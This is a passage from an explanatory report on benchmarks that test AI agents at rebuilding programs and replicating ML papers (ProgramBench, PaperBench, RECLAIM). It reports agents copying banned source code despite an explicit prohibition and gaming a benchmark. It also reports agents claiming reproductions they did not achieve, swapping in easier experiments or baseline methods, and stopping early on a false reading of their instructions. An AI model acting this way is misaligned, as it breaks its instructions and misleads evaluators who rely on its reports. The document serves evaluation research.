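But a model can benefit from memory without reciting anything. It may have read thousands of examples of jq commands with their output, and changing the programming language doesn't stop it from using that knowledge.

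Testing agents on altered programs, like testing them on altered documents, would be a better check. The researchers could change a few behaviours in each original program, for example by making cmatrix reject colour names in capitals, and generate new tests from the altered version.

### A written ban on looking up the source code

The instructions for the main test forbid agents from searching for the project's source code, even if they recognise the program, and from passing off the original as their own work. According to the prompt, an automated judge will disqualify violators, and their traces will go on an "online wall of shame."

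With internet access blocked, agents had little chance to break the first rule, so Yang and colleagues ran four models with unrestricted access and a prompt that still forbade cheating. Nine AI judges read each trace, and a run counted as cheating if at least five found a violation. The judges flagged 36% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% by Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% by Gemini 3 Flash, but only 1% by GPT-5 mini.

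For the first three models, 79–95% of the flagged runs involved looking up source code. Agents copied the project from GitHub, or installed it through a package manager and read the downloaded files. GPT-5 mini's low rate may be weak evidence of obedience, because the model did less of everything in the main test, averaging only 15 model calls per task.

The flags are only moderately reliable. The nine judges came from three model families, and for the three models with high rates they disagreed on 40–57% of tasks, though a single dissent counted as disagreement. Across all tasks, agreement corrected for chance was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement.

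Many disputes were about what the ban covered. While rebuilding a tool called handlr, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of third-party libraries that handlr depends on. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. In another task, the model read the public documentation for the original project's code, which four judges called cheating and five did not. The exact percentages therefore depend on how the ban is interpreted, but copying the original repository violates it under any interpretation.

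These agents had the ban in their prompt, so failing to find it doesn't explain the violations. Unlike the agents that took figures from outside an archive, they used a source that their instructions expressly ruled out. Agents also did poorly on prohibitions in the office tasks.

Yang and colleagues concluded that blocking the internet was safer than trying to detect violations. But Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that the ProgramBench team later found agents gaming the benchmark even with the internet blocked.

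### Reading, experimenting and software design

Yang and colleagues present ProgramBench as a test of software design, because the agent has to choose the language, files and structure. But the hidden tests check only behaviour, such as the exit code for a nonexistent colour, so a badly organised program can pass all of them. The finding that agents prefer a few large files comes from inspecting their code and does not affect their scores.

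A high score is good evidence that an agent learned what the program does, but weaker evidence that it read the manual, because it could also have learned from experiments and memory. Many command-line programs print a list of their options on request, so an agent could skip the documentation and start there. The traces of four representative models support this possibility only loosely. Between 23% and 34% of their actions involved the original program, and 13–16% involved reading files, including the agents' own code.

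Yang and colleagues tried two variations, and neither removes the manual. Removing it but keeping the program would show how much reading the manual helps. Agents might do only slightly worse on cmatrix, which has few options, but much worse on a tool like FFmpeg, where they are unlikely to find the right combination of options by trial and error.

Researchers could also learn more from the tests that agents already fail by checking whether the manual states the required behaviour and whether the agent ever saw it when running the original program. If the agent missed something in the manual, it has a reading problem. If the manual doesn't describe the behaviour and the agent never tried the command, it ran too few commands or the wrong ones. If the agent saw the right output but its program does something else, the fault is in the coding.

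## Replicating research from the published paper

An agent that replicates a study has to write the software, run the experiments again and check its results against the published ones. Papers rarely state every choice their authors made, and unless the code was released, the agent can't run the original to find what is missing, as it could when rebuilding a program from its manual. It needs prior knowledge to fill the gaps, which makes a failed replication harder to interpret than a broken handbook rule.

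### PaperBench and its weighted tree of criteria

OpenAI released *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) in April 2025. It tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, without the authors' code. The agent gets the paper, a file of clarifications from its authors and a machine with one GPU. It has to write the code for the experiments and a script that runs them. The evaluators then run the script on a clean machine to distinguish results the code produced from numbers the agent typed in.

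An author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. The agent doesn't see the rubric. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 yes-or-no criteria, of which 3,674 concern whether the code implements something correctly, 4,076 whether the script ran it, and 566 whether a result agrees with the paper.

Some criteria are very specific. For a paper on reinforcement learning, one criterion requires the program to rescale a reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down. An agent that hadn't read the paper closely would be unlikely to choose 32.

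The criteria are the leaves of a tree whose branches stand for parts of the paper. Each leaf or branch has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its siblings. A leaf scores 1 or 0, and a branch scores the weighted average of its children:

*S* = Σ *w_i* *s_i* / Σ *w_i*

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method improves accuracy. The top of the tree has two children, a leaf for the method's code (weight 1) and a branch for the main experiment (weight 2). That branch has two leaves of its own:

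| Leaf | Weight among its siblings | Share of the total score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code implements the method | 1 of 3 | 33.3% | Pass |
| The script trains the model | 1 of 4 | 16.7% | Pass |
| Accuracy improves as reported | 3 of 4 | 50.0% | Fail |

The experiment branch scores (1 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 4 = 0.25. The whole submission scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 3 = 0.5, although the agent didn't reproduce the paper's finding and the submission would score zero under strict grading.

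### The original scores and the human comparison

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the six models in the 2025 study, averaging 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the others scored less than 10%. Each model made three attempts per paper, with a limit of 12 hours.

Most models stopped well before the limit, usually claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial replication. The instructions did warn that an agent might not finish everything, but they also told it not to stop until it had reproduced all the core contributions. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and prompted agents to work one step at a time, o1's score rose to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1%.

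In early trials, models did not try to read the whole paper, so the researchers added a reminder to the prompt that the file reader shows one part at a time and that the agent must call it repeatedly. The published scores come from agents given this reminder, and an agent without it might do worse.

For a human baseline, the researchers recruited eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. Participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about, and the researchers collected three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

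On three of the papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. On the same papers, o1 scored 26.6%. It led at first but improved little after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the people because it uses their best attempt out of three but o1's average.

Scores by type of criterion show where the points came from:

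| | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, unable to stop early | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts (three papers) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Nearly all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0% came from code, and it earned almost nothing for execution or results. That suggests that code criteria carry more than half the weight and that an agent could get half marks without reproducing anything. Even the human participants rarely matched a result. The agents' scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average, although they had up to 12 hours.

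The model o3-mini graded the submissions. It was least reliable on code, where agents earned most of their points. Its F1 score against human graders was 0.72 on code and 0.94 on results.

### Scores in 2026

In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (April 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on all 20 papers and introduced AiScientist, in which a lead agent hands work to specialists. One specialist reads the paper and notes the methods, target figures, ambiguities and assumptions. Others plan, write code and run experiments, and all of them keep their notes and logs in shared files. Each run had one GPU and 24 hours.

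| System | Model | Average score | Agent's cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiScientist | GLM-5 | 33.7% | $12.20 |
| AiScientist | Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | $15.67 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 (xhigh reasoning) | 29.5% | $33.05 |
| PaperBench's basic agent | GLM-5 | 22.6% | $4.90 |
| PaperBench's basic agent | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.3% | $6.25 |

Removing the shared files lowered AiScientist's score by 6.4 points. That fits the idea that agents lose track of details over a long job, but the files held plans, error diagnoses and experiment logs as well as notes on the paper, so we can't attribute the whole drop to losing the notes.

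GPT-5.4 graded these runs, and grading all 20 papers once cost about $832. Chen and colleagues note that this cost limits how often anyone can repeat the evaluation. They give no margins of error for these scores, so the four-point gap between Codex and the best version of AiScientist could be partly luck. GPT-5.5 scored from 1.5% to 57.1% depending on the paper.

The rise from 21.0% to 33.7% since 2025 is also hard to interpret because the grader, the GPU and the time limit all changed. The 33.7% score doesn't show that agents are close to the human score of 41.4%, since the human score covers only three papers. Models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 aren't in the table and may do considerably better.

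### How RECLAIM chooses a claim and checks it

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) tests one result per paper. The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 papers from another leading conference, NeurIPS 2025. An AI classifier read each paper, identified its central claim and looked for released code, data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers then checked a pool of 200 by hand and kept 100.

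The target for each paper was fixed before any agent ran. It consists of the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim, and the result of that experiment. For example, one paper claims to improve an image classification model, and its target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite photographs. If a paper states no tolerance, a run has to come within 5% of the published figure, which in this example means between about 75.4% and 83.4%. For 35 of the papers, a run instead has to beat a baseline or reach a threshold.

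The papers fall into three tiers according to what was released with them. In the Run tier (34 papers), code, data and weights are all available. In the Retrain tier (33), the agent has to train the model itself because the weights are missing. In the Reimplement tier (33), there is no code, so the agent has to write the method from the paper.

The agent receives the paper's source text, its supplement, links to the released material, and the target figure. Salunkhe and colleagues withhold the settings that produce that figure, so the agent has to find them in the paper. This makes the task partly a reading test even when the code is available. The agent also gets a budget of up to 96 hours on an H100 GPU, which should be ample for the experiment.

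Claude Sonnet 5 audits each run and scores it from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction. The auditor treats the agent's report as unverified, traces each number to the command that produced it, and can recompute results from saved outputs. An agent that copies a number from the paper or substitutes an easier measurement gets zero.

Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's F1 score against their grades was 0.82. If they accepted about as many runs as the auditor did, they would have rejected roughly 13 of the 73 runs it accepted as reproductions.

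At least one of its other verdicts looks harsh. DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated a released object-detection model and got the published 46.3%, but scored only 4 because the target described training the model. The paper was in the Run tier, where agents should only need to run or evaluate what the authors released.

### What agents reproduced

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
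| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% | 18% |

Every agent did worst without code. The difference between the other two tiers is small overall, and even DeepSeek's drop from 41% to 27% could be chance. Each agent tried each paper once. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the strongest agents would do.

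The Run tier result is surprising because the best agent failed on most papers even though everything needed was available. Salunkhe and colleagues report that agents now score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an earlier test of rerunning released code. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to work, and it starts the agent from that code.

Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing time budget, so a lack of time doesn't explain the failures. For the 12 papers with the largest budgets, agents used about 6% of the budget and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

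Agents also misjudged their own work, sometimes claiming too many reproductions and sometimes too few. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, and the auditor credited it with 27.

### Why the other runs failed

A language model read each run and assigned one main cause. The researchers reread 36 runs whose labels were invalid or contradicted the verdict.

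| Main outcome or cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment, but the result missed the target | 76 |
| Wrote its own version of the method without checking it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran a different experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong model, dataset or scale | 38 |
| Stopped before producing a number | 31 |
| Couldn't get the software to install or run | 24 |
| Never started the experiment | 13 |
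| Reported a number that came with the authors' files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The remaining 72 runs have the label "reproduced". (The auditor accepted one more, which the labelling model put under the wrong model or dataset.)

The most common mistake agents made was leaving their version unchecked. This happened 63 times, 38 of them in the Reimplement tier. A paper usually gives a baseline figure next to its main result, so an agent can build the baseline first and compare its figure with the paper's. In one run, the paper's baseline reached 61.4% and MiniMax-M2.7's copy reached 54.2%. The agent listed both figures in its notes but kept building on the faulty copy, and it finished about 25 points short of the target.

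In other runs, the agent chose an easier experiment than the one in the claim. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this at its sixth step on one paper, before writing any code, because the easier experiment was "the cleanest to implement." It had evidently distinguished the two experiments, so this was a poor decision more than a failure to read.

### Credit for code and a check of the claim

PaperBench's partial credit and RECLAIM's single target measure different things. Code criteria can show that an agent implemented a particular detail, such as the 32 reward levels, even if the experiment later crashed. They also help distinguish weak agents that would all score zero on results.

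PaperBench has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, that grades only the code and never runs it, so code that looks right can score well even if it doesn't work. On Code-Dev, o1 scored 43.4%, and its scores across papers had a correlation of only 0.48 with its scores on the full test. Researchers still use Code-Dev because it's cheaper. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a small subset of it and limits PaperBench's own agents to one hour. Scores from such studies can't be compared with those in the 2026 table above.

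Checking the claim gives better evidence that the whole replication worked, but a failure doesn't show which part went wrong. A replication can also pass despite a missed detail. An agent that divided the reward into 20 levels instead of 32 might still come within 5% of the published result. RECLAIM's auditor reduces this risk by comparing the agent's method and settings with the paper's, but it doesn't have an author's list of hundreds of details to check.

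RECLAIM's intermediate scores can show larger differences between models than the pass rate alone. In the Retrain tier, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 6 or more (at least a partial result) on 23 of 33 papers, compared with 9 for MiniMax-M2.7. The gap in full reproductions was much smaller, at 9 papers to 5.

### Details that the paper leaves out

People also struggle to replicate papers from the text alone. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 effort in which Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. In their own set of 100 papers, they could take the computing time for the target experiment directly from only 20 and had to estimate it for the other 80.

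PaperBench's builders dealt with missing detail mainly by asking the papers' authors. They first screened out papers that seemed too vague to replicate, then wrote to 42 authors and got help from 20. The agent receives the authors' clarifications, but some reference information goes only to the judge. Experiments that appear only in an appendix don't count. Agents may look up background on the web, but not the authors' code or other people's replications. A program searched the logs for banned web addresses, and the builders disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

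The clarifications make PaperBench a fairer test of reading, because a low score is less likely to result from flaws in the paper. They also make the task easier than ordinary replication, where authors may not answer questions. Running the same agents without them would show how much the clarifications help.

RECLAIM gives agents only what each paper's authors released, with no further clarifications, and excludes papers that depend on unavailable data or paid services. Released code can supply a setting that the paper omits, which may be one reason agents did better when they had the code. But an agent without code also has more to write and more chances to introduce a bug, so the lower scores in the Reimplement tier don't reflect missing detail alone.

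Code can also contradict the paper. For seven papers, a released configuration file or model description gives a different setting from the one in the text. In another case, the target required a setting of 0.9, but the paper's script never passed it on, so the program silently used 0.5. An agent that ran the script unchanged would have tested the wrong version of the method. Muse Spark 1.2 noticed the error, fixed the script and got 98.90%, compared with the published 98.89%.

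Agents can therefore legitimately use prior knowledge here, unlike in the handbook tests. If a paper doesn't give a learning rate, choosing a common one is sensible, but replacing a detail the paper does state with a more familiar one is a mistake.

Muse Spark 1.2 tried to replicate a paper on compressing an image classifier. It first implemented the paper's unusual training rule as it understood it, but accuracy was only 11.8% after two passes through the data. A standard rule reached 83.3%, so the agent switched to that and eventually got 89.3%. It reported success because the target was 79.0%. The auditor gave it zero because the standard method was the baseline that the paper argued against.

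*NatureBench* (2026) gives agents a scientific problem and data but withholds the source paper's method, so they have to discover one that matches or beats the published result.

### Whether a failure comes from a missed detail

In some failures, the agent had the information it needed but misapplied it. One target was a 3.25% error on a route-planning problem with an optional component switched off, but a bug in the paper's script kept the component on. Qwen3.6-27B found the bug, then asserted in its next step that the component was off. It had just copied out the paper's table, which gave an error of 3.25% without the component and 2.86% with it. It got 2.86% and reported a successful reproduction.

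The compression case is less clear because the agent may have copied the training rule wrongly, or the paper may omit something needed to make the rule work. A successful human replication from the same text would help settle this.

The same problem affects the 76 runs that carried out the right experiment but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't have anyone reproduce the papers on the same machines, so they can't separate an agent's mistakes from random variation, different hardware or errors in the papers. In one such run, the original authors' file contained 200 test questions, although their paper stated 300. MiniMax-M2.7 disclosed the difference and reported 39% accuracy against the paper's 46%, a result that closer reading might not have changed.

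Of the 327 unsuccessful runs, 83 failed because the agent ran the wrong experiment or measured the wrong model or dataset, the causes that look most like reading failures. This count is a poor estimate of how often agents missed details, because some of those agents knowingly chose an easier task, and some of the unchecked programs may contain details that the agent misread.

Researchers could get a more precise count from PaperBench by marking whether the detail behind each criterion is in the paper, in the authors' clarifications or in neither, as Zhong and colleagues did with the source material for CL-bench. They could then check the trace to see whether the agent had opened the relevant passage before it failed. Starace and colleagues break their scores down by type of criterion, but not by where the required detail appears.

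Researchers could also alter the paper, for example by changing the 32 reward levels to 20 in the text and the rubric, and then check the agent's code for the new number.
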